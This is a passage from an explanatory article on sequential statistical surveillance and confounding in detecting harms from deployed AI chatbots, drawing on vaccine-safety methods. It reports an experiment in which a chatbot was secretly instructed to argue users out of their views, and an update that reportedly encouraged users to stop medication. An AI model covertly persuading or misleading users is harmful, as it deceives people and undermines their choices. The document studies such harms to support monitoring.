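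The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, who also devised the tree scan, solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. The null hypothesis is that the relative risk is 1, and the alternative is that it is anything above 1. At each look, the test uses whichever relative risk fits the data best. If E is the number of cases expected so far without any added risk, and c is the number observed, the best fit is c / E. For Poisson counts, the log-likelihood ratio is then

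LLR = (E − c) + c × ln(c / E)

when c is greater than E, and zero otherwise. Analysts recalculate it whenever data arrive and raise an alert if it reaches a critical value. They also set an upper limit on the length of surveillance, measured in expected cases. If E reaches the limit without an alert, monitoring ends.

Suppose that after about seven months the analysts expected 6 cases and have observed 13:

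LLR = (6 − 13) + 13 × ln(13 / 6) ≈ 3.05

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) lists exact critical values for a false-alarm rate of 5%, including those from the 2011 paper on MaxSPRT. For a limit of 10 expected cases, which is one year in the example, the critical value is 3.47. The 13 cases therefore don't raise an alert, although a single test would have given a p-value of 0.009. A fourteenth case at the same point would raise an alert, because it would lift the LLR to 3.86.

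A longer plan needs a higher critical value because it allows more chances for a false alarm, but the increase is small. The value is 3.30 for a limit of 5 expected cases, 3.63 for 20 and 3.95 for 100.

### What early detection costs

If the model doubles the risk, a single test at the end of the year has an 84% chance of raising an alert. MaxSPRT has a 69% chance over the same year, but its alerts come after about five months on average. Analysts can recover the lost power by monitoring for longer. This takes few extra resources once the data are coming in, as Kulldorff and Silva point out, whereas an alert a few weeks earlier can spare many people outside the monitored population from harm.

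Analysts can also require a minimum number of cases before an alert. Without that minimum, two cases in the first five days of the example would trigger an alert. Ruling out such early alerts leaves more of the false-alarm allowance for later tests, so the critical value falls. The table applies Kulldorff and Silva's figures to the example, assuming that the risk doubles and that analysts test continuously.

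| Planned length | Minimum cases | Critical value | Chance of an alert | Average time to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 3.47 | 69% | 5.0 months |
| 1 year | 3 | 3.06 | 73% | 4.9 months |
| 1 year | 6 | 2.69 | 77% | 5.1 months |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.28 | 80% | 6.0 months |
| 2 years | 1 | 3.63 | 92% | 8.4 months |
| 2 years | 6 | 3.00 | 95% | 7.9 months |

With a minimum of six cases, the 13 cases in the worked example would raise an alert. In the preprint of the same paper, Kulldorff and Silva (2015) suggest a minimum of three to six, since a higher minimum delays detection of large risks. Analysts still need to count from the first user, because the first few cases may come very early.

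Sometimes the data arrive only after many people have used the product, as could easily happen with AI if linking the records took months. The critical value can then be lower because the analysts ran no early tests that could have raised false alarms. For example, the critical value is 2.59 instead of 3.47 if 2 of the 10 expected cases are expected by the first test. Deliberately delaying the first test has no such advantage over requiring a minimum number of cases.

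### Matched comparisons and revised records

The Poisson form needs an accurate expected count, which usually comes from past records. If analysts instead match each user with a similar non-user, they can use the binomial form, whose LLR for equal groups is calculated as in the tree scan. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, used this form to monitor facial paralysis after a meningitis vaccine, with a critical value of 2.89. By week 14 there were three cases among vaccinated adolescents and none among the controls, for an LLR of 2.08. In week 16 a control developed the condition, and the LLR fell to 0.52. By week 106 there were five cases in the vaccinated group and six among the controls. If the first five cases had all been in the vaccinated group, the LLR would have reached 3.47 and raised an alert.

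Both forms assume that records don't change after a test, but insurers and hospitals often correct theirs. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which a third of cases should fall in the four weeks after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. The probability that all of the first four cases fall in that period is then 0.012, which is low enough for an alert in their plan. If a correction later moves one case out of the period, the relevant probability is that of three or more cases out of four, which is 0.11. They propose deciding beforehand how many such corrections the test should withstand and setting stricter thresholds to match. Tests of an AI system would need a similar margin if developers sometimes corrected their records of which version a person had used.

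### Weekly testing in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

MaxSPRT was developed for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans set up in 1990. The network began routine weekly testing in 2005. According to Davis, each site sent only five to ten variables a week, such as counts of people vaccinated and of those with each outcome, by age and sex. The method then spread. Leite (2018) found 31 vaccine systems that tested in near real time, and 44% of them used the Poisson form and 24% the binomial form.

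The Datalink's best-known success concerns MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Children had previously received the MMR and chickenpox vaccines as separate injections. In trials before approval, 21.5% of children had a fever after the first dose of MMRV, compared with 14.9% after the separate injections (Marin, Broder and colleagues, *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine*). Fever can cause seizures in young children, but the trials were too small to show whether MMRV caused more seizures than the separate injections.

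*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein et al., 2010) describes how the Datalink tested six outcomes each week in children aged 12 to 23 months: seizures, low platelet counts, brain inflammation or meningitis, loss of coordination, allergic reactions and arthritis. For seizures, analysts compared the number in the 42 days after vaccination with the number they expected based on earlier recipients of MMR.

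Seizures crossed the threshold after at most about 43,000 doses. Kaiser Permanente Washington says the alert came after 43,353 doses, but CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* gives that figure as the number of doses in the follow-up study that the alert prompted. The Datalink recorded its first doses in early 2006, and the researchers presented their findings to the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008. The advisers then withdrew their preference for MMRV over separate injections.

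The final analysis by Klein and colleagues compared 83,107 MMRV recipients with 376,354 children who had received the separate injections on the same day. Seizures were 1.98 times as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. The researchers found a similar result when they compared each vaccine's recipients with themselves at later times. Marin and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Merck, found a relative risk of 2.2 in a separate study. CDC now recommends separate injections for the first dose unless the parents prefer MMRV.

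This type of harm was already known, but it occurred at an unexpected rate. The Datalink detected it because the fevers had led researchers to add seizures to the list. For the earlier meningitis vaccine, Lieu and colleagues chose outcomes that were clearly defined, serious, plausible and already present in passive reports, because they wanted to test suspicions rather than generate them. Such a list reduces false alarms but excludes most unanticipated harms.

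Weekly testing is also not always faster than doctors' reports. Lieu and colleagues applied MaxSPRT retrospectively to records of a rotavirus vaccine that caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. It would have raised an alert in May 1999, after 16 weeks, at about the time doctors' reports were first revealing the problem. Weekly testing should have a greater advantage for common illnesses, which reports tend to miss.

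### Tests that analysts can stop or extend at any time

MaxSPRT requires analysts to plan ahead because they compute the critical value from the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. In 2024 slides, the health-data research network OHDSI called this requirement "very inconvenient" and proposed updating the probability of harm as data arrive instead. It also objected that standard MaxSPRT ignores bias in the records. Planning is even harder for AI because nobody outside the company knows how many people will use a model or when the company will replace it.

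Anytime-valid tests need no schedule or end date. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the product is harmless. In a 1:1 comparison, the next case is equally likely to come from either group if the product is harmless. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, bets a third of the current stake that the case will be a user. If it is, the stake grows by a third, and if not, it shrinks by a third. If the product is harmless, the bet is fair, so the stake stays the same on average.

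Mathematicians call the running value of a fair game a martingale. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Analysts can therefore look as often as they like and raise an alert at 20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. The stake at any moment is an e-value, meaning a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no harm. If 30 cases come from users and 12 from comparators, as in the convulsions example, the stake is

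(4/3)³⁰ × (2/3)¹² ≈ 43

and the analysts have an alert.

For Poisson counts, a bet on a doubled risk gives a stake of 2^c × e^(−E). In the earlier example, with 13 cases (c) and 6 expected (E), this is 8,192 × 0.00248, or 20.3, just enough for an alert that MaxSPRT would not have raised. MaxSPRT needs a higher threshold because it uses the relative risk that best fits the data already collected, which makes the result look stronger than a fair bet would.

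A poor bet can lose nearly the whole stake, as a bet on a doubled risk does when there are 120 cases and 100 expected. Wald's test has the same problem. Analysts can protect against this by dividing the stake among several possible risks. If they put a third each on relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 3, the 13 cases bring the total to only 13.3, and they need a fourteenth case for an alert, as with MaxSPRT. For AI, betting is probably the better choice when the length of monitoring is uncertain, while MaxSPRT remains reasonable for a fixed plan such as a year of monitoring one stable version.

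### Sequential tests of user reports

Jessica Dai and other researchers have proposed applying the same methods to reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) imagine a nonprofit that collects complaints from people refused a loan by a bank's algorithm. The nonprofit would look for any group that the algorithm harms more often than others. An earlier paper by Dai and others, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), treats this as a sequential test with a correction for the number of groups. In records of mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

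Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants. If its members suffer harm and report it at the same rates as everyone else, about 20% of reports should come from them. An analyst could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the true share is a third. Each report from the group would multiply the stake by (1/3) / 0.2, and each other report would multiply it by (2/3) / 0.8. If 10 of the first 20 reports came from the group, the stake would reach 27. That would exceed the alert threshold of 20 that applies if the analyst tests only this group. If the analyst tested 50 groups, a simple correction would raise the threshold to 1,000.

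This works even if nobody knows how many harms go unreported, as long as reporting rates are similar across groups. A group whose members are twice as likely to report a harm could trigger an alert without suffering any extra harm. The method could identify a harmed group that nobody expected, but only among people who have noticed a problem. Free-text reports can also reveal a new type of harm. Dai and colleagues cite complaints from April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. They caution that many serious flaws affect too few people to attract such attention online.

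### What monitors of deployed models watch

Most statistical monitors for deployed models test something their designers chose in advance, and few track what later happens to users. Dolin and colleagues propose a framework for models that make clinical predictions, excluding large language models. It first tests whether the patients, or the relationship between their data and their diagnoses, have changed since the model's release. It then tests whether performance, such as accuracy, has fallen by more than an agreed amount, and whether errors are concentrated in particular groups of patients. These tests need correct diagnoses, which often arrive late or not at all.

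*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, describes an anytime-valid monitor that tracks a chosen error rate and is not triggered by changes in the data that don't increase that rate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, by Richter and colleagues, describes a test that uses betting to compare the distribution of a chosen score, such as toxicity, between a language model's outputs and those of an earlier version.

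A developer could use such monitors to catch many faults quickly, since a model produces outputs continuously, whereas hospital diagnoses take months to arrive. But like other performance monitoring, they would miss a rise in insomnia among users. To detect that, analysts would have to apply sequential tests to health outcomes, as the Datalink does.

### When the model changes during a test

A vaccine normally stays the same while the Datalink monitors it, but a chatbot may change several times during a test. Analysts then have to decide whether evidence from the old version still counts. The table shows two invented cases in which a version either doubles the risk or has no effect.

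| Harmful versions | Cases on the old version | Cases on the new version | LLR for the new version alone | LLR for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 5 (5 expected) | 20 (10 expected) | 3.86 | 2.77 |
| Both | 10 (5 expected) | 10 (5 expected) | 1.93 | 3.86 |

A test that continues across both versions can miss a harm found only in the new one, because the old version's harmless months dilute the signal. Restarting the test with the new version avoids this but throws away half the evidence if both versions are harmful. Analysts do not know which case applies, so they should run both tests. The critical value is 3.47 for a single version with a limit of 10 expected cases, and 3.63 for both versions together with a limit of 20. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, analysts must divide it between the two tests, which raises both critical values somewhat.

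A betting test that continues through model updates stays valid, because every bet is fair as long as no version is harmful. An alert means that at least one version probably raises the risk, but it doesn't show which one. Analysts must still assign cases to versions, which is hardest just after an update. They could leave out cases from that period or count them only in the continuing test.

### Dividing the false-alarm budget

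Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among tests is usually called alpha spending. Silva and Maro report that analysts in some studies have restarted their plan after a problem with the data, as though they had used none of the allowed rate, and consider this unsatisfactory. Restarting the plan at every update of an AI system would have the same fault. If a company released a harmless new version every month and analysts allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%.

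One remedy is to give each of ten planned versions a tenth of the budget, or 0.5%. A stake would then have to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold, but this takes less than twice as long because stakes grow exponentially when the harm is real. If a version with a million users doubles the risk of an illness that normally strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, a bet on a doubling would take roughly seven weeks to reach 200, compared with four to reach 20. The longer wait is still a serious problem if the company replaces the version after a month.

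If nobody knows how many versions there will be, analysts can allow each new version a smaller chance of a false alarm, such as 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. But halving the chance each time would leave only 0.005% for the tenth version, which may be the most dangerous. Budgeting by year and accepting a known number of false alarms would often be more sensible, especially if checking them takes little work. Dolin and colleagues point to methods for a continuing stream of tests that control the proportion of alerts that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm.

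Repeated scans of all outcomes also raise the chance of a false alarm. TreeScan corrects for the number of outcomes in one scan but not for the number of scans. For 12 monthly scans, analysts could require a p-value below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, in each. They could also use a sequential version of the tree scan. Li and colleagues found one vaccine study that used it.

With e-values, analysts could keep a separate stake for each outcome. For 2,000 outcomes, the simplest correction multiplies the threshold of 20 by 2,000, so a stake would have to reach 40,000. Detecting a doubled risk of the same illness among a million users would then take about 14 weeks on average, compared with four if analysts had named the illness beforehand. With ten million users, the 14 weeks would shrink to about a week and a half, if outcome records arrived that quickly.

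## Choosing a comparison group and dealing with confounding

A sequential test can show that a product's users fall ill more often than expected and that chance is an unlikely reason, but not that the product is responsible. With chatbots, an obvious alternative explanation is that people in distress may seek them out, and someone in the early stages of an illness may sit up all night talking to one.

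*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may have caused some of that depression, but any of three kinds of bias could produce the same figure even if it caused none.

### Why users may appear sicker

Confounding by reason for use arises when whatever leads people to use a product also raises their risk of harm. Drug researchers call it confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* (Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras, 2019) reviewed 117 articles on bias, and about a third of them mention it. A lonely person, for example, may be more likely both to want a chatbot's company and to become depressed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese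 college students in which depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning. Either confounding or a harm that only companionship use causes would explain this pattern.

In reverse causation, an undiagnosed illness leads to the exposure. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports that studies find a strong link between painkillers and advanced prostate cancer, especially for short-term use. The link arises because men take painkillers when the cancer has already spread to their bones and hurts. Similarly, a person entering a manic episode may stay up until morning using a chatbot, weeks before seeing a doctor.

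Researchers can follow people over time to try to establish which came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months and found some evidence for both directions. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

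Detection bias arises when doctors are more likely to find or record the same illness in one group than in another. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of antidepressant trials, where a patient who reports sexual side effects may reveal that they are taking the real drug, and staff may then watch them more closely and record more of their other symptoms. Publicity could create the same bias in studies of chatbot users. After news stories about chatbots and delusions, families may take a heavy user to a doctor sooner, and doctors may ask more questions. If doctors normally record 50% of cases but publicity raises this to 70% among users, the measured relative risk will be 1.4 even if users fall ill no more often than anyone else.

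### Comparing new users of similar products

To reduce confounding, drug safety analysts usually compare people who have just started a product with people who have just started another one for the same purpose. Fralick and colleagues did this when they compared canagliflozin with other diabetes drugs. Everyone in both groups had diabetes, so the disease could not by itself explain a difference between them. Analysts prefer new users because people who suffer early side effects tend to stop, so a group of long-standing users consists largely of those who tolerated the product.

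The two groups may still differ in age, past illness and other characteristics. Analysts therefore estimate a propensity score for each person, the probability that someone with their recorded characteristics would choose the product under study. They then match people with similar scores and check that the matched groups are alike.

In the earlier invented example, people with a history of an illness were more likely to use an AI model. Of the 40,000 people with a history, 30,000 used the model, so their score is 0.75. Of the 160,000 without one, 70,000 used it, so their score is 0.44. Among people with the same score, users and non-users fall ill at the same rate, so the false doubling of risk disappears. With only one characteristic, analysts could have compared users and non-users within each group without a score, but the score lets them account for hundreds of characteristics at once.

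This works only for characteristics that someone has recorded. Suppose loneliness triples the risk of an illness, and 40% of new users of a companion chatbot are lonely, compared with 20% of new users of a general assistant. If neither product has any effect and the records don't mention loneliness, the relative risk will be

(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.8 / 1.4 ≈ 1.29

Better records reduce this problem. One study of montelukast, an asthma drug with a warning about psychiatric side effects, judged the severity of patients' asthma from how much health care they used. A later FDA study, *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, also used diagnoses, test results and doctors' notes. A study of chatbots would need similar records of people's distress from before they started using a chatbot, and hardly any database contains them.

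A suitable comparison product is also hard to find. Another chatbot attracts similar people, but if both chatbots double the risk, the comparison will show no difference. Analysts could avoid this by using a meditation app or an online forum, but those probably attract different people. Newcomers are becoming scarce too, because most people who start using a new version have used earlier ones.

Matching also doesn't remove reverse causation, unless early symptoms drive people equally to both products. In the cancer example, researchers can leave out the first year of painkiller use. Analysts of chatbots could similarly ignore diagnoses in the first month or two after someone starts using one, but they would miss any harm that appears quickly.

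### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled design compares periods in the same person's life. In its simplest form, analysts take only people who had the outcome and calculate

RR = (cases in exposed time / exposed time) ÷ (cases in unexposed time / unexposed time)

Because each person serves as their own comparison, factors that stay constant, such as genes, childhood and long-standing loneliness, cannot confound the result, even if nobody recorded them. This is a great advantage for studying chatbots. Confounding can still come from anything that changes over time, such as age, season, a divorce or the beginning of an illness.

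*Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations in children* (Man, Coghill and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Methylphenidate is a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and British doctors and patients had sent in 105 reports of psychosis or hallucinations in people taking it. The researchers searched the Hong Kong hospital records of 20,586 young people who had received the drug and found 103 with a first psychotic event. Such events were about as common during treatment as at other times (rate ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.53 to 1.97), but 4.64 times as common in the 90 days before treatment. The likely explanation is that the children's behaviour had worsened, and the psychiatrists who saw them noticed the psychosis and also prescribed the drug. The interval for the treatment period is wide enough that the drug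 could still raise the risk considerably.

Early symptoms of an illness could lead people to use a chatbot more, creating a false excess of diagnoses during heavy use. Suppose analysts follow 100 people, each of whom is diagnosed with the same illness at some point in a 50-week period. These people normally use a chatbot heavily in one week out of five, and their use has no effect on the illness. About 20 of the 100 diagnoses should fall in weeks of heavy use.

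Now suppose early symptoms appear shortly before the diagnosis and make people restless, so their chance of heavy use doubles from 20% to 40% in the four weeks ending with the week of diagnosis. Each person then has an average of 10.8 weeks of heavy use instead of 10, but 40 of the diagnoses fall in weeks of heavy use.

| | Heavy-use weeks, all patients | Diagnoses in them | Other weeks | Diagnoses in them | Rate ratio |
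|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms don't affect use | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Early symptoms double heavy use | 1,080 | 40 | 3,920 | 60 | 2.4 |

The chatbot appears to more than double the risk, although the illness caused the use. Man and colleagues could treat the 90 days before treatment separately because the early psychotic events came before the prescription. That wouldn't work here, because the heavy use starts before the diagnosis. If analysts knew when the symptoms began, they could use that date instead of the diagnosis date and leave out the four weeks of symptoms, and the ratio would return to 1. But many mental illnesses begin so gradually that neither patients nor doctors can say when they started. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a guide to these designs, advises against using them for illnesses with an unclear onset.

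A diagnosis can also change a person's later exposure. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer hospital admissions than usual in the 28 days before vaccination, apparently because people who had just been ill put off the vaccine. If relatives take away a patient's phone after a breakdown, the following months count as unexposed, and the link between chatbot use and the illness will look stronger than it is. If the patient instead turns to the chatbot for company while recovering, the link will look weaker than it is, which may hide a harm.

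Growth in AI use can bias the case-crossover, a self-controlled design that compares a person's exposure just before an illness with their exposure at some earlier time. Suppose 20% of people use a chatbot in a given week in January and 30% in June. For people who fall ill in June, the odds of use will be at least 1.7 times as high in June as in January, just because more people use chatbots by then. Analysts can measure this trend in people who stayed well and divide it out, provided the trend would have been the same in those who fell ill.

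Self-controlled designs work best when exposure comes and goes and the harm follows quickly. They would suit a study of road accidents after nights of heavy chatbot use, but would be a poor choice for studying a dependency that develops over two years. Almost all the exposed time would come after the unexposed time, and many other things would have changed.

### Before and after a release

When a company changes its model, the exposure of millions of people changes on a date that has nothing to do with their health. For this reason, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* suggests using changes in safety filters or regulation as natural experiments. If hospital admissions for some illness jump after a release, and the users are the same people as before, their reasons for choosing the product probably don't explain the jump.

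Other things often change when a new model is released. It attracts new customers, and some old ones leave. Companies may add features, change prices or raise usage limits on the same day, so an increase in harm may come from longer use rather than the model's behaviour. Rivals release models at about the same time. News coverage of the launch may make doctors and families more alert to harm, which reintroduces detection bias. The season and political events can also affect the comparison. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6.2 in November 2026, shortly after the US midterm elections and as winter approached. If the rollout is gradual, no single date separates the periods before and after the release.

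Analysts can remove changes that affect everyone by looking at a second group over the same period. Suppose the rate of an illness among users rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 after a release, while among non-users it rises from 10 to 12. The users' rate has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the non-users' by 1.2, so the estimated effect is

1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the release both rates would have grown by the same factor. That assumption is more credible if the rates moved together in earlier years, but analysts can't test it for the period after the release. Publicity about chatbots would still distort the result, because it affects users more than non-users.

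A release that the company later reverses, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, is more informative. If a harm becomes more common with a release and returns to its earlier rate when the company withdraws it, there are fewer alternative explanations than for an increase alone. However, a week or so between release and withdrawal is long enough to reveal only harms that appear almost immediately.

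### What randomising versions can show

Developers can assign versions of an AI system at random to enormous numbers of people, which drug regulators can't easily do with a drug once it is on sale. On average, the two groups will then contain equal numbers of lonely people and of people about to fall ill. If users don't know which version they have, publicity should affect both groups alike. Randomisation therefore deals with all three biases, as long as analysts compare the groups as originally assigned and can follow both equally well.

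Suppose a developer has ten million users and gives a random half of them a new version that raises the risk of an illness by 20%, from 10 to 12 per 100,000 a year. After a year, the developer should see about 600 cases on the new version and 500 on the old. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Even the largest drug approval trials could not detect such a small increase in such a rare illness.

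A staged rollout gives the same protection only if the order is random. Companies often give a new model to paying subscribers or to one country first, and those people differ from other users. Even with a random order, the comparison ends when the last group receives the update. A two-week rollout will not reveal a harm that takes six months to develop unless the developer keeps some people on the old version.

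The more basic limit is that both groups use AI, so the comparison measures only the ratio between the two versions' risks. As the table shows, that ratio may reveal little about the risk of using either version.

| Risk on old version, compared with no AI | Risk on new version, compared with no AI | Result of the randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

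In the second row, the two versions are equally harmful, so comparing them reveals no harm. In the third, the new version looks protective although it still raises the risk by half. AI therefore has the claimed advantage over drugs only for harms that an update introduces or removes. For harms that all versions share, a drug trial with a placebo group is the better design.

Researchers can recruit a comparison group that doesn't use AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Because they also tested ordinary campaign advertisements, they could conclude that the models were more persuasive than the advertisements.

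In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for these assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others (p = 0.028) and reported meeting more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

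This is fairly good evidence that AI use can displace human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group, though a reweighted analysis gave similar results. People had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Stopping for two weeks also may not reverse the effects of years of use.

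*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness. This is compatible with the effect Zhao and colleagues found, since taking up a companion for three weeks is a different change from giving up an assistant that one has relied on for years. Their effect was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer.

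### A trial of repeated exposure

Most experiments on AI and opinion consist of a single conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small doses add up. They built their own chatbot, with the functions of a commercial one, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks so that they would grow familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

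- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

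All participants could earn $4 a week for holding at least ten conversations. After the eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, and the response rate was about 81% in every group.

The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was not statistically significant. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the hidden instruction's effect grew over time.

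One reason was the low dose. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered basic income in a conversation. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics for discussion, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, and their views moved no further. Another reason is probably that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

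The instruction was partly noticeable. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues note several limits. They chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot, both of which may have increased the effect. But the instruction was restrained, the model had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. A company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. They had also planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was small, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted or appeared late.

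For surveillance, the trial is a reason not to estimate population harm by multiplying the effect of one laboratory conversation by the number of users. The news story and suggested topics would have distorted a before-and-after comparison, but because of randomisation they reached every group equally and so can't explain the difference between groups. As everyone used a chatbot, though, the trial measured the effect of one instruction and not of chatbot use.

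This trial could also find harms that leave no official record only if the researchers had chosen them beforehand and measured them in every group. If the instruction had made people anxious or damaged their friendships, the questions on basic income would not have shown it. Analysts could scan recorded diagnoses and deaths afterwards without choosing any in advance, but this trial was far too small for that. Among 3,160 people over eight weeks, the expected number of cases of an illness that affects 10 in 100,000 people a year is about 0.05. Finding an unanticipated illness would take a randomised rollout to millions of people, linked to their health records.

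### When one person's use affects others

These comparisons usually assume that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and AI easily causes it. A user may pass on an AI's bad medical advice to a parent, or spend less time with a friend, who then becomes lonelier. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a person's use can also change what an algorithm shows their peers.

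Interference can make a harm look smaller than it is. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' risk of an illness from 10 to 20 per 100,000, and contact with users raises everyone else's from 10 to 15. Comparing users with non-users gives a relative risk of 20 / 15, or 1.33, although the chatbot has doubled the users' risk. Randomising individuals doesn't help, because people on different versions live together and talk to each other.

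Developers could instead randomise whole towns or schools, so that most of a person's contacts have the same version. If they randomise by region, they can also compare regional totals without linking anybody's records. The price is statistical power, because people in the same place resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each town and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same town. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.001, the study needs twice as many people. Randomising towns also fails to contain influences that travel online, and it can't remove ambient exposure to systems that every town shares.

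### When almost everyone is exposed

Comparisons with non-users will become harder as AI spreads. Suppose 95% of a region's million residents use chatbots. If an illness affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, the other 50,000 residents would have only about five cases a year, too few for a useful comparison. They would also differ from users. In the 2025 survey that *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* analyses, 73% of US adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. The last non-users may differ even more.

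Analysts could use records from before chatbots became common, but the population and the way doctors diagnose illness have changed since then. They could compare heavy users with light ones, but illness may cause heavy use, and the comparison would miss any harm that light use is enough to cause. Self-controlled designs are often useful when a vaccination campaign reaches nearly everyone, as Bots and colleagues note, but they need periods without the exposure or its effects, and people who use AI every day have few such periods.

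Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments in which people temporarily stop using AI will become more important for this reason. Health agencies could run them every year with new volunteers, preferably for more than two weeks each time. These experiments could detect changes in common outcomes such as sleep or loneliness. Detecting changes in rare illnesses would require hundreds of thousands of people to give up AI for months, so the best time to collect data on non-users is while there are still many of them.

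## Using negative controls to measure the bias that remains

Even a careful comparison leaves some bias, or systematic error, from confounding, detection bias and faulty records. Collecting more data reduces random error, the effect of chance on the counts, but not systematic error. Systematic error therefore makes up more of the total error in larger databases, as *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* explains.

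Suppose an AI model is harmless, but its users see doctors slightly more often than other people, so the records show 5% more cases of every illness among them. For an illness that strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, with an alert whenever p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alert depends on the number of users:

| Users followed for a year | Cases expected | Average cases recorded | Chance of a false alert |
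|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10.5 | 7% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1,050 | 47% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,500 | Over 99.9% |

An ordinary p-value accounts only for chance. With 100 million users, chance cannot explain even a 5% excess, so the excess is highly significant even if the model caused none of it. Few drugs have that many users, but the main chatbots do.

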